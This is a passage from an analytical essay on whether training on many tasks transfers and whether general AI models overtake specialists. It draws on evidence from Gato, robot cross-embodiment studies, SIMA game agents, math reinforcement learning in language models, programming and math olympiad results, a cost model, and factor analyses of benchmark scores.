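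The scoring method was also generous. DeepMind tested each network every 100 steps during fine-tuning, averaged neighbouring tests and reported the highest average. Sourbut listed this among his complaints about the paper's presentation. Picking the best moment raises every network's score, so it inflates the scores more than it distorts comparisons between networks. The bigger problem is that the experiment had only four target tasks and found two small gains over same-family training, which is too little to show how often training on many tasks helps.

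### 60% against 0.5%

Gato's most striking transfer result comes from a real robot arm. In all the stacking data that Gato had trained on, the arm put a red block on a blue one. DeepMind then asked Gato to put the blue block on a green one, with block shapes that weren't in the training data. People steered the arm with a 3D mouse for 2 hours and 45 minutes to record 500 demonstrations. After fine-tuning on these, Gato succeeded in 60% of its attempts. A network that learned the task from scratch succeeded in 0.5% (1 of 200). It usually moved the arm towards the blue block and occasionally placed the block on the green one, but the stack almost never held.

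The 59.5-point difference is certainly transfer, but the experiment can't show which training tasks produced it. Gato's pretraining included about 387,000 successful episodes of the same kind of arm stacking similar blocks in simulation, and another 15,000 or so on the real robot. The network trained from scratch had none of these. Gato had also trained on hundreds of unrelated tasks. Either the stacking episodes or the unrelated tasks could account for most of the difference.

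To separate them, DeepMind would have needed a third network, pretrained only on the red-on-blue stacking data and then fine-tuned on the same 500 demonstrations. If x is the success rate of that network, the total splits into two parts:

59.5 = (x − 0.5) + (60 − x)

The first part is the effect of the stacking data, and the second is the effect of the rest of Gato's training. The rest of the training would have raised the score by 40 points if x were 20 and lowered it by 5 if x were 65, but the headline comparison would be the same in both cases.

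Another, smaller difference between the two networks may be the data they trained on for the new task. DeepMind found that Gato did better when about a tenth of its fine-tuning data came from simulated demonstrations of that task. The paper says the baseline trained on "the blue-on-green data", so it is unclear whether the baseline's data also included simulated demonstrations.

An appendix comes closest to the missing comparison. It tests the 364-million-parameter network in simulation instead of on the real arm, with the original red-on-blue goal and new block shapes. Pretraining on stacking data alone gave the best results overall. After fine-tuning on a single episode, that network matched a specialist trained on 35,000 expert episodes, and with more episodes it did better. Pretraining only on the simulated bodies of the DeepMind Control Suite also beat pretraining on the full mix, both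 with no fine-tuning and with a lot of it. The team concluded that Gato might not be using what it had learned from text when it adapted to the robot.

The stacking data therefore probably explains most of the 60%. But the real task had a new goal as well as new shapes, and the larger Gato may have made better use of its other training. DeepMind found that larger networks needed fewer episodes to adapt to new block shapes. But it compared pretraining mixes at only one network size, so its experiments didn't test the main forecast of those who saw Gato as a landmark, that unrelated data would help more as networks grew.

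### Transfer between robots

Later robotics research has mostly focused on the narrower question of whether data from one robot body helps another. This matters because recordings from any one robot are scarce. Open X-Embodiment (2024) was an early attempt to solve the problem by combining recordings from many kinds of robot. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (Sridhar, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Open X-Embodiment and related work showed that some skills transfer between bodies, but that the combined data often did little better than data from the target robot alone.

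The newer systems are vision-language-action models, which start from a model already trained on images and text and then learn to produce robot movements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) tested one on three robots: the two-armed ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms, and the humanoid Apollo. The team trained one version on data from a single robot, a second on data from all three, and a third on data from all three using Motion Transfer, a new architecture and training recipe meant to align movements across bodies. They alternated between the versions on the same physical robot, so that a change in lighting or a worn gripper would affect all of them equally.

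Data from other robots generally helped, and Motion Transfer increased the benefit. The size of the effect depended on how much data each robot already had. ALOHA had plenty, so simply adding the other robots' data did less for it. The Franka arms had a moderate amount and benefited more. The humanoid had the least data and improved most. Motion Transfer made less difference for the humanoid, perhaps because its body is so unlike those of the other robots.

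The team also tested each robot on tasks that only another robot had demonstrated. The full version did much better than models trained on a single robot. This is evidence that skills can transfer between robots, but the baseline is easy to beat, because a model trained on a single robot was never trained on the task. A harder test would compare the full version with a model trained on a few dozen demonstrations of the task by the robot being tested.

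Sridhar and colleagues came close to that design. They simulated four kitchen tasks, such as moving an object from a counter to a sink, and generated demonstrations on three source robots. They then trained models for other target robots, using 50 human demonstrations per task on each target. Some models had no earlier robot data, while others had 900 demonstrations per task from the same robot as the target, or 900 or 3,000 per task from the source robots. The team ran each model 100 times on a fixed set of scenes and reported the best result from three saved versions.

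Their main finding is that a model uses other robots' data much better if it also learns to predict something the robots have in common. They tried predicting outlines around the relevant objects, short descriptions of movements such as "move left and down", and the path the gripper will trace across the camera image. The gripper's path was generally the most useful. Excluding the faucet task, which the models could learn without much help, these extra predictions improved results by 5% when the model had only the target's 50 demonstrations, by 15% with 900 from other robots, and by 19% with 3,000.

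With these predictions, 3,000 demonstrations from other robots often worked as well as 900 from the target robot, or better. This suggests that one demonstration from the target robot is worth roughly three from other robots. The result held for two target robots whose grippers appeared in the source data. For a third, with a gripper that no source robot had, results were well below those from same-robot data.

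On two real arms, adding simulated data from other robots raised task progress by only 7%, and adding the extra predictions raised it by a further 28%. These percentages are uncertain because the tests had only 10 to 30 runs for each combination of robot and task. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation made transfer easier than usual, because all the robots had the same tasks, scenes and range of camera positions.

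### One model for five robots

The BeingBeyond team's *Being-H0.5* (2026) compares a generalist with specialists built from the same model. The team first trained that model on 35,000 hours of data, including 16,000 hours of first-person video and 14,000 hours of recordings from 30 kinds of robot. They then made a specialist for each of five physical robots and one generalist for all five, covering ten tasks with 30 to 60 minutes of demonstrations each. They also made versions of both kinds of model without this initial training to find out what it contributed.

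The tests were unusually careful for robotics. A server picked the model at random and hid its identity from the operator, who recorded only success or failure. By default, each model had 20 trials in each prepared layout.

The specialists won in most categories, but the generalist was only slightly behind and occasionally ahead. Without the 35,000 hours, the specialists still worked reasonably well, but the generalist did much worse. It seems that a model trained on all five robots together needs broad training first, or else what it learns from one robot interferes with what it learns from another.

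The team trained one model on two sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO and RoboCasa, and compared it with a specialist model for each. The joint model had twice as many training steps, so it spent about as long on each set as the specialist did. On LIBERO, the joint model succeeded in 97.6% of attempts and the specialist in 98.9%. With 500 trials in each of four groups of tasks, this small difference is probably not due to chance in the trials. On RoboCasa, the scores were 53.3% and 53.9%, a difference too small to be meaningful with 1,200 trials each. Joint training gave one model both sets of skills with almost no loss in success rate, but it didn't make the model better at either.

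In the same paper, the measured benefit of pretraining depended heavily on the set-up. The team fine-tuned the model on five demonstrations per LIBERO task, starting either from the version pretrained on the 35,000 hours or from the original vision-language model. When they kept the parts that process images and language fixed during fine-tuning, the extra pretraining raised average success by 25.8 points, from 51.3% to 77.1%. When they let every part learn, the gain was 4.6 points, from 77.2% to 81.8%. When the fully trainable model learned all the groups of tasks together, the gain was only one point, from 84.1% to 85.1%, and the score in the group about handling different objects fell from 94.6% to 90.2%.

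The team also saw the generalist use a humanoid to attempt tasks that only other robots had demonstrated, such as opening a drawer and putting objects inside. It succeeded only occasionally, and its movements were less precise.

### Games with the same controls

The Boxing result suggested that pretraining on other games can be useless or even harmful. But training on many environments helped SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent that follows written instructions in 3D games and research environments. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) compared one agent trained on many environments with agents that each trained on a single one. All of them learned by imitating recordings of human players, saw only the screen, and acted through the keyboard and mouse.

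Across seven environments, the broadly trained agent scored 67% higher on average than agents trained on a single environment. It scored higher in every environment, and each difference was statistically significant. The single-environment agents are a fairly strong baseline because each had all the recordings from its own environment and the same pretrained image-processing networks, so any advantage should come from training on the other environments.

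The 67% may still be somewhat too high. Nearly every agent trained for 1.2 million steps, and an agent that sees only one game for that long may memorise its recordings and play worse. In Goat Simulator 3, where it had little data, DeepMind guarded against this by using the version of the single-game agent that performed best, after 400,000 steps, but it didn't do this for the other games. It also trained each comparison agent only once, but trained the main agent three times.

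DeepMind then trained agents on all but one of the environments and tested them on the one left out. In some cases, the image-processing networks had already been trained on images from that environment, which makes the results harder to interpret. They hadn't been for Goat Simulator 3, and the agent still did about as well as one trained only on that game. The agent new to the game was better at skills that many games share, such as walking down a hill, while the single-game agent was better at actions specific to Goat Simulator.

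These games have much more in common than Atari games do. A forward key and a mouse click usually do similar things in each of them, and written instructions such as "go to the spaceship" describe the goal in the same language. In Atari games, the same joystick movement can do something different in every game. The Boxing and SIMA results are therefore compatible, and the shared controls and instructions probably explain much of the difference between them.

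*SIMA 2* (2025) reports a harder test of SIMA's successor, which is built on Gemini. The agent attempted the survival game ASKA and a set of Minecraft tasks called MineDojo, both entirely new to it. The original SIMA completed only two kinds of MineDojo task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, and its success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA's in each game. People who had played other video games, but not these two, succeeded on about 19% of first attempts in MineDojo and 32% in ASKA. DeepMind considers SIMA 2 close to that level but warns against reading much into the comparison, because people often ran out of time, whereas the agent tended to explore badly.

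The baseline here is the older SIMA rather than an agent trained on one game. SIMA 2 added Gemini's knowledge of the world, more training data, and a stage of reinforcement learning. It's clearly more general than the older SIMA, but this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from practice in other games.

DeepMind tested Gemini without any game training. On the ten environments used to train SIMA 2, the small model it was based on succeeded 3.2% of the time and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. The SIMA 2 paper concludes that the ability to act in such worlds doesn't emerge from training on text and images at current scale and that developers have to train for it directly.

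That conclusion may already be out of date, at least for robots. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of attempts on 42 simulated robot tasks without fine-tuning for them. The best trained robot policy tested succeeded in 19.34%. Guiding a gripper is a different problem from fast keyboard control, and Astra's training may still have included robot data. But the result shows that a general model can now compete with trained policies at some physical control.

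In the other direction, learning to play games made SIMA 2 worse at reasoning. DeepMind tested it on standard exams after it had learned from the recordings of play, and again after reinforcement learning. It scored 25.5% lower than the original Gemini model on competition mathematics after the first stage and 15.4% lower after the second. On graduate-level science questions the losses were 16.3% and then 19.5%, and on programming 4.0% and then 8.4%. The paper calls this a minor regression. Some robot models do far worse, losing the ability to hold a conversation entirely, but almost a fifth of the science score is still a substantial loss.

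### From mathematics to everything else

Language models raise the same question in a form that matters more for the systems of 2026. Developers now train them heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. If that training also improves medical reasoning or planning, progress in a few easily checked subjects would mean progress in many others.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that were good at mathematics had not made similar gains in other subjects. The training method predicted whether gains would carry over better than a model's size or design did. Models tuned by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while those tuned by imitating worked solutions often lost some.

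These models differed in many ways, so the team ran a controlled experiment. They took Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with about 14 billion parameters that had not yet been tuned to answer questions, and trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated solutions by a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and training rewarded those with the right final answer. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

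| Test | Before tuning | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
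| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Recognising false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved all eight other scores. Imitation lowered six of them, even though it improved mathematics nearly as much. This is good evidence that, with the same data, the training method can determine whether learning one task helps or hurts performance on others.

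The size of the benefit is harder to judge, again because of the baseline. A model without tuning often fails to give answers in the form a test expects, so some of the improvement may reflect better formatting rather than better reasoning. The planning test is the most suspect, since both methods raised its score from about 11% to over 65%. It also has a large effect on the average for the four tests of reasoning outside mathematics, which rises from 30.2 to 51.0 with reinforcement learning (the paper prints 60.0, which doesn't match its own four scores). Without the planning test, reinforcement learning still does better than imitation, but its gain is about half as large. It raises the average from 36.6 to 46.2, while imitation leaves it almost unchanged at 37.5.

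Format may also explain the worst losses. A model that scores 2% at recognising false statements has probably stopped giving usable answers. That's a serious problem for users, but developers could fix it much more easily than they could restore lost knowledge.

Huan and colleagues also measure transfer with an index, which divides the average relative improvement on other tests by the average relative improvement in mathematics. The index can give odd results when the improvement in mathematics is small, as it was for a third copy of the model, which imitated short solutions without long reasoning. Because of that small improvement and the planning test, its index for other kinds of reasoning is 741.5%, more than nine times that of reinforcement learning. The same copy got worse at programming and medical questions.

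To explain the difference between the methods, the team compared each model's internal activity and outputs before and after training. Reinforcement learning changed both less than imitation did. This makes sense because a model that learns from its own attempts only shifts towards answers it could already produce, whereas imitation trains it to match another model's style. But the measurements of internal activity don't fully fit this explanation. On the tests that need little reasoning, the average shift was almost the same, at 36.9 for reinforcement learning and 38.2 for imitation, yet the average scores were 53.2 and 21.1 respectively.

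SIMA 2's reinforcement learning stage recovered part of the loss in mathematics but made science and programming slightly worse, so reinforcement learning doesn't protect other abilities in every setting. This doesn't directly contradict Huan and colleagues' controlled result, because SIMA 2's rewards came from games and questions about game screens, and the stage followed imitation instead of replacing it. Their result also comes from one mid-sized model and one subject, while the leading developers of 2026 work with much larger models and more varied training.

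### Similarity, scarcity and cost

The most consistent pattern across robots, games and language models is that training transfers when the tasks share something the network can reuse and the target has little data of its own. For Gato's arm, the shared part was probably stacking. For SIMA, it was the controls and the language of the instructions, and for the model that Huan and colleagues trained, it was presumably working through problems in steps. The humanoid Apollo had little data of its own, which explains why it gained most from other robots' data even though it resembled them least.

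Similarity between tasks doesn't always predict whether training on one will help with another. Gato's training data included dozens of games with the same screen format and joystick as Boxing, but training on them didn't help it with Boxing. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, however, also improved a model's answers to questions about a conversation, though the two tasks have little in common. Better formatting may explain some of the improvement, so a more direct test would start with a model that already answers questions properly.

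For judging the pace of AI progress, the most useful measure would be how many demonstrations an agent needs to learn a new task. If training on many tasks helps with others, the number needed to reach, say, 80% success should fall as the number of earlier tasks grows, even when none of them closely resembles the new one. None of these experiments measures this directly, because they change the kind or amount of earlier data and then compare scores. Sridhar and colleagues' exchange rate comes closest. It shows that data from other robots can substitute for data from the right one, but that more of it is needed. It applies to the same tasks on different robots, so it can't show whether learning to use a sink reduces the number of demonstrations needed to learn to fold a shirt.

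## Do general models overtake specialists?

A generalist can benefit from varied training and still perform worse than a system built for one job. *A Generalist Agent* reports that Gato reached the average human score in 23 Atari games, while a network with the same architecture that DeepMind trained only on Atari beat human scores in 44. Only about a fifth of Gato's training samples came from Atari, so an Atari-only network would see the games about five times as often in a run of the same length. Gato may therefore have done worse because it had less Atari training, not because other tasks interfered.

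Gato came closer to the specialists in the grid world BabyAI. On the hardest level it scored 75%, while two published systems scored 77% and 90% after training on a million demonstrations of that level alone. Gato's data contained an average of about 100,000 episodes per level.

The Gato team thought that a larger network, or reinforcement learning on the recorded games, might help Gato match the Atari agents it had imitated. They also wrote that generic models that make better use of computation have tended to overtake specialised ones "eventually". If this pattern continues, a single training run can advance many fields at once. Otherwise, each field needs its own effort, and a more capable generalist is weaker evidence of progress elsewhere.

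### Sutton, Drexler and the moving boundary

The Gato team supported that historical claim by citing "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped at first but later held them back. Methods based on search and learning eventually did better because they keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

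Sutton's argument is about methods, though, and a general method doesn't have to produce a general model. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning algorithm for chess, Go and shogi, but trained a separate network for each game. The Gato team went further than Sutton and predicted that one network trained on everything would also overtake specialists. That may be true, but the history of chess programs isn't evidence for it.

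In "Reframing Superintelligence", a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler instead expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a limited job. He expected some of them to develop new services, so that together they could do anything a general agent could do, without any one system having to do it all. He thought progress could still be very fast, because AI would automate more and more of AI research.

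The DeepMind safety researcher who found Gato unsurprising in 2022 made a similar prediction, that separate networks using one another as tools would be far more useful economically than a single network. The researcher therefore thought that Gato, which did most tasks worse than specialists and did nothing new, mattered little for forecasts. A robot that could follow an arrow drawn on a picture would have interested the researcher more, because earlier specialists probably couldn't do that.

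In a more precise version of this view, the researcher held that a single network trained from end to end will beat an assembly of human-designed parts on any given task once it has enough data, parameters and computation. Below that threshold the assembly wins, and the threshold is higher for harder tasks. As resources grow, single networks take over one task after another, while engineers build new assemblies for tasks that were previously too hard for either approach. Both sides can therefore point to real examples at any given date, so the useful evidence is how the two approaches compare on the same task over time.

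### Programming contests and the mathematical olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, provides one such comparison. OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of its o1 reasoning model with extra training in programming. The model generated 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask, and OpenAI's engineers designed the procedure that chose which to submit. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives its score as 213 points with 50 submissions, below the gold-medal cutoff of about 360. With 10,000 submissions it would have scored 362.14.

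OpenAI later tried the same six problems with o3, a newer and more general reasoning model. The team generated only 1,000 programs per problem and chose among them much more simply, and o3 passed the gold cutoff with 50 submissions. It had also learned to carry out part of the engineers' strategy on its own, such as writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one.

This result is good evidence that a general model can make last year's hand-built methods unnecessary, but it isn't a clean test of generality because the newer model was also stronger overall, and the comparison can't separate that from the change in approach. The version of o3 in this test also had fresher training data than the one OpenAI used for its other contest results, so it may have seen online discussion of the contest problems. Running o3 with and without the old selection procedure would have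 shown whether the procedure still helped.

Later teams still found such procedures useful. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold level on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. Their software generated many programs, grouped those that behaved alike, ranked the groups and submitted programs from each in turn. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model, trained in several subjects, that scored 439.28 on the same contest, also enough for gold. For each subtask, it generated 40 new programs per round for up to 50 rounds, using the judge's earlier verdicts. It also solved 10 of the 12 problems from the 2025 world finals of the main university programming contest.

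By September 2026, developers were building specialists again. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a general recipe for contest programming, then a model and submission procedure built specifically for IOI 2026 using lessons from that earlier work. Developers seem to treat each stronger general model as the starting point for the next specialist, which is roughly what the safety researcher's moving boundary would predict.

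General models also overtook specialised systems on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, within a single year. In 2024, Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language that a computer can check, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025, an advanced version of Gemini read the problems in ordinary English, solved five of six within the contest's time limit and scored 35 points, enough for gold. An experimental OpenAI reasoning model got the same score.

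The comparison is imperfect because the two years had different problems and the Gemini version wasn't purely general. Google DeepMind had trained it further on mathematical reasoning and given it a collection of good solutions and some hints on how to approach olympiad problems. Still, the developers no longer needed a separate system for geometry or a formal translation of each problem. A disadvantage of the general approach was that people had to grade its English proofs, while a computer can check AlphaProof's formal ones.

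### General models at the controls of a robot

Specialists might seem safer in robot control, because web text and photographs contain few motor commands. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Show-Harness*, using a harness that gives a general vision-language model a short list of moves, such as one step to the left or closing the gripper. For each robot, a small program turns the chosen move into a motion of 2 or 4 centimetres, and the model receives new camera images before it chooses again. The ten main tasks were simple. A real robot arm had to put one of five objects on a plate or in a bowl, with 10 trials per task.

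Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 89% of trials without fine-tuning for robots. Two models made for robot control, π0.5 and GR00T, succeeded in 39% and 35%, although both were fine-tuned on 164 demonstrations collected for the study.

Most of that gap probably comes from the harness, not from Gemini's breadth. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a general model with only 2 billion parameters on the same demonstrations as the robot models. It chose from the same list of moves as Gemini and succeeded in 86% of trials. The robot models had to learn continuous movements from the demonstrations, which is harder than choosing "left" or "down". Gemini's main advantage on these tasks was that it needed no demonstrations.

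Breadth mattered much more when the robot had to reason about what to do. In one pair of tasks, the arm had to find a block hidden under one of three cups and arrange scattered letters to spell "SHOW". Gemini succeeded in 85% of trials, the small model in 10% and π0.5 in none. When Gemini supplied step-by-step instructions, the small model's success rate rose to 70%, but π0.5's rose to only 5%. A large general model that plans for a small, cheap one is close to Drexler's picture of systems using one another as tools.

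The harness contains a lot of specialised engineering. On the five tasks with a plate, Gemini's success rate fell from 96% to 60% without the component that divides a task into steps. In another test, the team replaced the names of the moves with arbitrary symbols, and Gemini, which had to discover what each one did, succeeded once in 20 trials. A general model can therefore replace specialised training for some robot tasks while still depending on people who know how robots work. GPT-6 Astra narrowly outperformed trained policies in Qin and colleagues' simulated tests, which supports the same conclusion, but neither result shows that general models are ready for fast or delicate movements.

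### Where specialists still lead

On long household tasks, policies with narrower training did much better than a shared model. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, reports tests on 100 simulated tasks, such as cooking hot dogs or tidying a bedroom, that took people almost six minutes on average to demonstrate. A single model trained on all 100 tasks completed 27.2% of 1,000 attempts, while a set of policies, each trained on some of the tasks, completed 40.6%. Counting partial success, the shared model met 46% of the tasks' goal conditions and the set of policies met 60%.

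The difference of 13.4 percentage points overstates the benefit of specialisation. The team used earlier tests to choose a policy and settings for each task, so the specialists also gained from a choice among several versions. They also had far more parameters in total, with 25 trained networks in place of one on the first 50 tasks. The researchers say that a comparison with equal parameters and computation remains to be done. An entry built on the same kind of policy, without the team's correction system, scored 30.95% on the competition's hidden tests. Some of the advantage on the public tests may therefore come from choices that happened to suit those tests.

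Broad training also helped make these specialists good. In a separate experiment on 12 of the tasks, a policy that started from a general vision-language model succeeded in 13.3% of attempts, while one that started from weights trained on all 100 tasks succeeded in 39.7%. Transfer from the other 88 tasks may explain part of the gap, but the better policy had also had more practice at the 12 tasks, since they were among the 100. The team's best result, 45.4%, came from adding a general model that monitors the chosen policy, diagnoses its failures and sends it corrections.

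Other robot studies have found smaller gaps. In *Being-H0.5*, the joint model almost matched its specialists. On RoboCasa, it was slightly better at picking up and placing objects, with 40% success against 36%, but worse on the remaining tasks that didn't involve doors or drawers, with 52% against 57.6%. The household tasks are much longer, so small errors have more time to accumulate, which may be why specialisation helped more there.

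Chess is the clearest case of a lasting specialist. The strongest players are dedicated engines such as Stockfish, which examines millions of positions a second and runs on a phone. Stockfish also shows why Sutton's claim should be kept separate from the Gato team's. Its developers gradually replaced hand-written rules for judging positions with a small neural network, as Sutton would have expected, but the result still plays only chess. A language model with access to a computer can run Stockfish when it needs a good move.

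Predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence is also still mainly a job for dedicated networks, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold. Its newest major version, AlphaFold 3, covers more kinds of molecule than its predecessor and has less geometry built into its design, so it is more general within its field but still a specialist. Both chess and protein structure have plenty of data in an unusual format and a clear measure of success. Protein structure is also valuable enough to justify a dedicated system.

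### LeCun and Hassabis on whether intelligence can be general

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, The Decoder reported. He argued that human intelligence seems general to people only because they can't imagine most of the problems they can't solve. People deal well with the physical world and with one another, he said, but computers easily beat them at chess.

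Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder quotes him calling brains "extremely general". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. This follows from the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. But he argued that a brain, or a large AI model, could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

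LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He granted that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could compute anything, but said this would be hopelessly inefficient for most problems. That seems right as far as it goes, and it makes efficiency more useful to argue about, because what a system could learn in unlimited time has little bearing on whether it will beat a specialist next year.

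In 2026, LeCun and colleagues proposed replacing the goal of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". They argued that a definition based on human abilities isn't general, and that developers should embrace specialisation and aim for systems that can quickly learn to surpass people at important tasks. This standard judges a system by how well it learns rather than by what it can already do. LeCun doesn't think current language models meet it. According to The Decoder, he says that real intelligence means solving new problems without prior training.

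Although Hassabis defended the concept, he said at Davos in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported. The argument also doesn't settle whether general models will overtake specialists, because a model could become the best available programmer, mathematician and robot controller without meeting either man's standard for intelligence.

### When one model costs less than many

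Adaptability also matters economically, because a general model that is slightly worse than the specialists may still replace them if it is cheap to adapt. Suppose a generalist costs F to build and a to adapt to each task, while a specialist costs s per task. For n tasks, the generalist is cheaper when

F + an < sn, or n > F / (s − a)

The generalist can become cheaper overall only if adapting it to a task (a) costs less than building a specialist (s). If building the generalist costs F = 100, with s = 5 and a = 1, both approaches cost 125 at 100/(5 − 1) = 25 tasks. For 10 tasks, specialists cost 50 and the generalist costs 110. For 100 tasks, specialists cost 500 and the generalist costs 200.

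The formula applies when the generalist performs as well as the specialists and costs no more to run. If weaker performance or higher running costs make the generalist worth v less on each task, the threshold becomes F/(s − a − v). With v = 2 the threshold doubles to 50 tasks, and with v = 4 or more the generalist is never worth building. Running costs can be large. Chen and colleagues' robot needs repeated calls to a frontier model just to put a block on a plate, while a small specialist could run on a local machine.

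But most companies don't have to build the generalist. If ten companies share the cost equally, each pays 10 and the threshold falls to 2.5 tasks, so the generalist is cheaper from the third task onwards. A business that rents access to a language model is in roughly this position. *Being-H0.5* makes the related practical point that nobody wants to maintain a separate trained model for every set of tasks.

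General models can also make specialists cheaper. Chen and colleagues trained their small model on demonstrations that included some from a frontier model operating the robot, and the fine-tuning took only a few GPU-hours. In the example, if such help cut s from 5 to 3, the threshold would rise from 25 tasks to 50. Better general models could therefore lead to more specialists, as they apparently have in contest programming.

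These costs affect how quickly AI spreads to new uses, which is different from how quickly it becomes more capable. For example, a laboratory that spends 10 units a month on specialists would add two tasks every month. A rival that spends the same on a generalist would add none for the first ten months and then ten a month, catching up at 25 tasks after twelve and a half months. To outsiders, the rival would suddenly seem to be moving five times as fast, even if its system were no better at any task than the specialists.

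Upgrades magnify the effect. If the laboratory replaces its generalist with a better one, up to 25 tasks may improve in the same week, or more if it has added tasks since. These improvements would span many fields but come from one training run, so treating each as separate evidence would overstate the case for faster progress.

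## Do abilities rise together?

Developers usually announce a new model with a long table of scores. If a single underlying ability drives most of those scores, twenty higher scores are closer to one piece of evidence for fast progress than to twenty. A gain in mathematics would then predict gains in programming, planning and tests that nobody has run yet. Otherwise, each score is evidence only about its own subject, and a forecaster has to check each subject separately.

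### One number for many tests

Psychologists have argued about the same question since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence, lay behind all the scores. Researchers now apply his idea to AI by treating models as the people taking the tests. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescale each column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then describe each score as

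z(i, j) = λ(j) · g(i) + e(i, j)

Here z(i, j) is the rescaled score of model i on test j, and g(i) is the model's general ability. The loading λ(j) is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and e(i, j) is the remainder that general ability doesn't explain. For a model with g = 2 and a test with a loading of 0.9, the predicted score is 1.8 standard deviations above average. If the model scores 1.5, the remainder is −0.3. When g accounts for much of the variation across the table, researchers call it a general factor.

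The usual way to estimate g is principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the share of the variation that this first component explains is

share = (1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

Five tests that correlate with one another at 0.8 give a share of 84%. Five unrelated tests still give 20%, and more by chance if there are only a few models. The share therefore depends partly on the number of tests, which makes it risky to compare percentages across studies.

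### How much the general factor explains

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the scores of 77 openly available language models on eight tests, ranging from common sense to programming. The first principal component of the scores was roughly an average of all the tests, and it explained nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Together, the three explained about 97%.

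Within each family of models, meaning one design trained at several sizes, the first component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the computation used in training:

S ≈ θ · log C + ν

S is the model's ability, C is its training computation, and θ and ν differ between model families. Some developers get more ability out of the same computation, but a given level of ability predicts about the same scores in every family. Ruan and colleagues used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent. This is better evidence for the method than a high percentage, because they did not use GPT-4's results to fit it.

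Those models are now old, but newer studies have found the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used a closely related technique to analyse 156 models on ten widely used tests. One factor explained 75% of the variation, and every test had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one factor explained 90% of the variation for 19 models on five tests.

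*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the first component explains a smaller share of the variation, about half, in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score per model. Epoch AI's collection is much more varied than the others, and the team had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models. When the team compared tests in pairs, the median correlation between models' rankings was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different ones. So a mathematics test predicts which models will do well at programming almost as well as another programming test does.

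Epoch AI also found a second component in its analysis, though its statistical significance was borderline. Models that scored high on it were good at office tasks and operating a computer, but relatively weak at understanding video and very hard mathematics. The analyst couldn't explain this combination until a colleague recognized it as typical of Anthropic's Claude. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

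The number of factors a study finds depends on which tests and models it includes. *ADELE technical blog* gives this as the reason one 2023 analysis found three factors in language models and another found only one. None of these studies includes robot control, so even if one factor explains a large share of the variation in scores, they can't show that skill at computer tasks and skill at controlling robots rise together.

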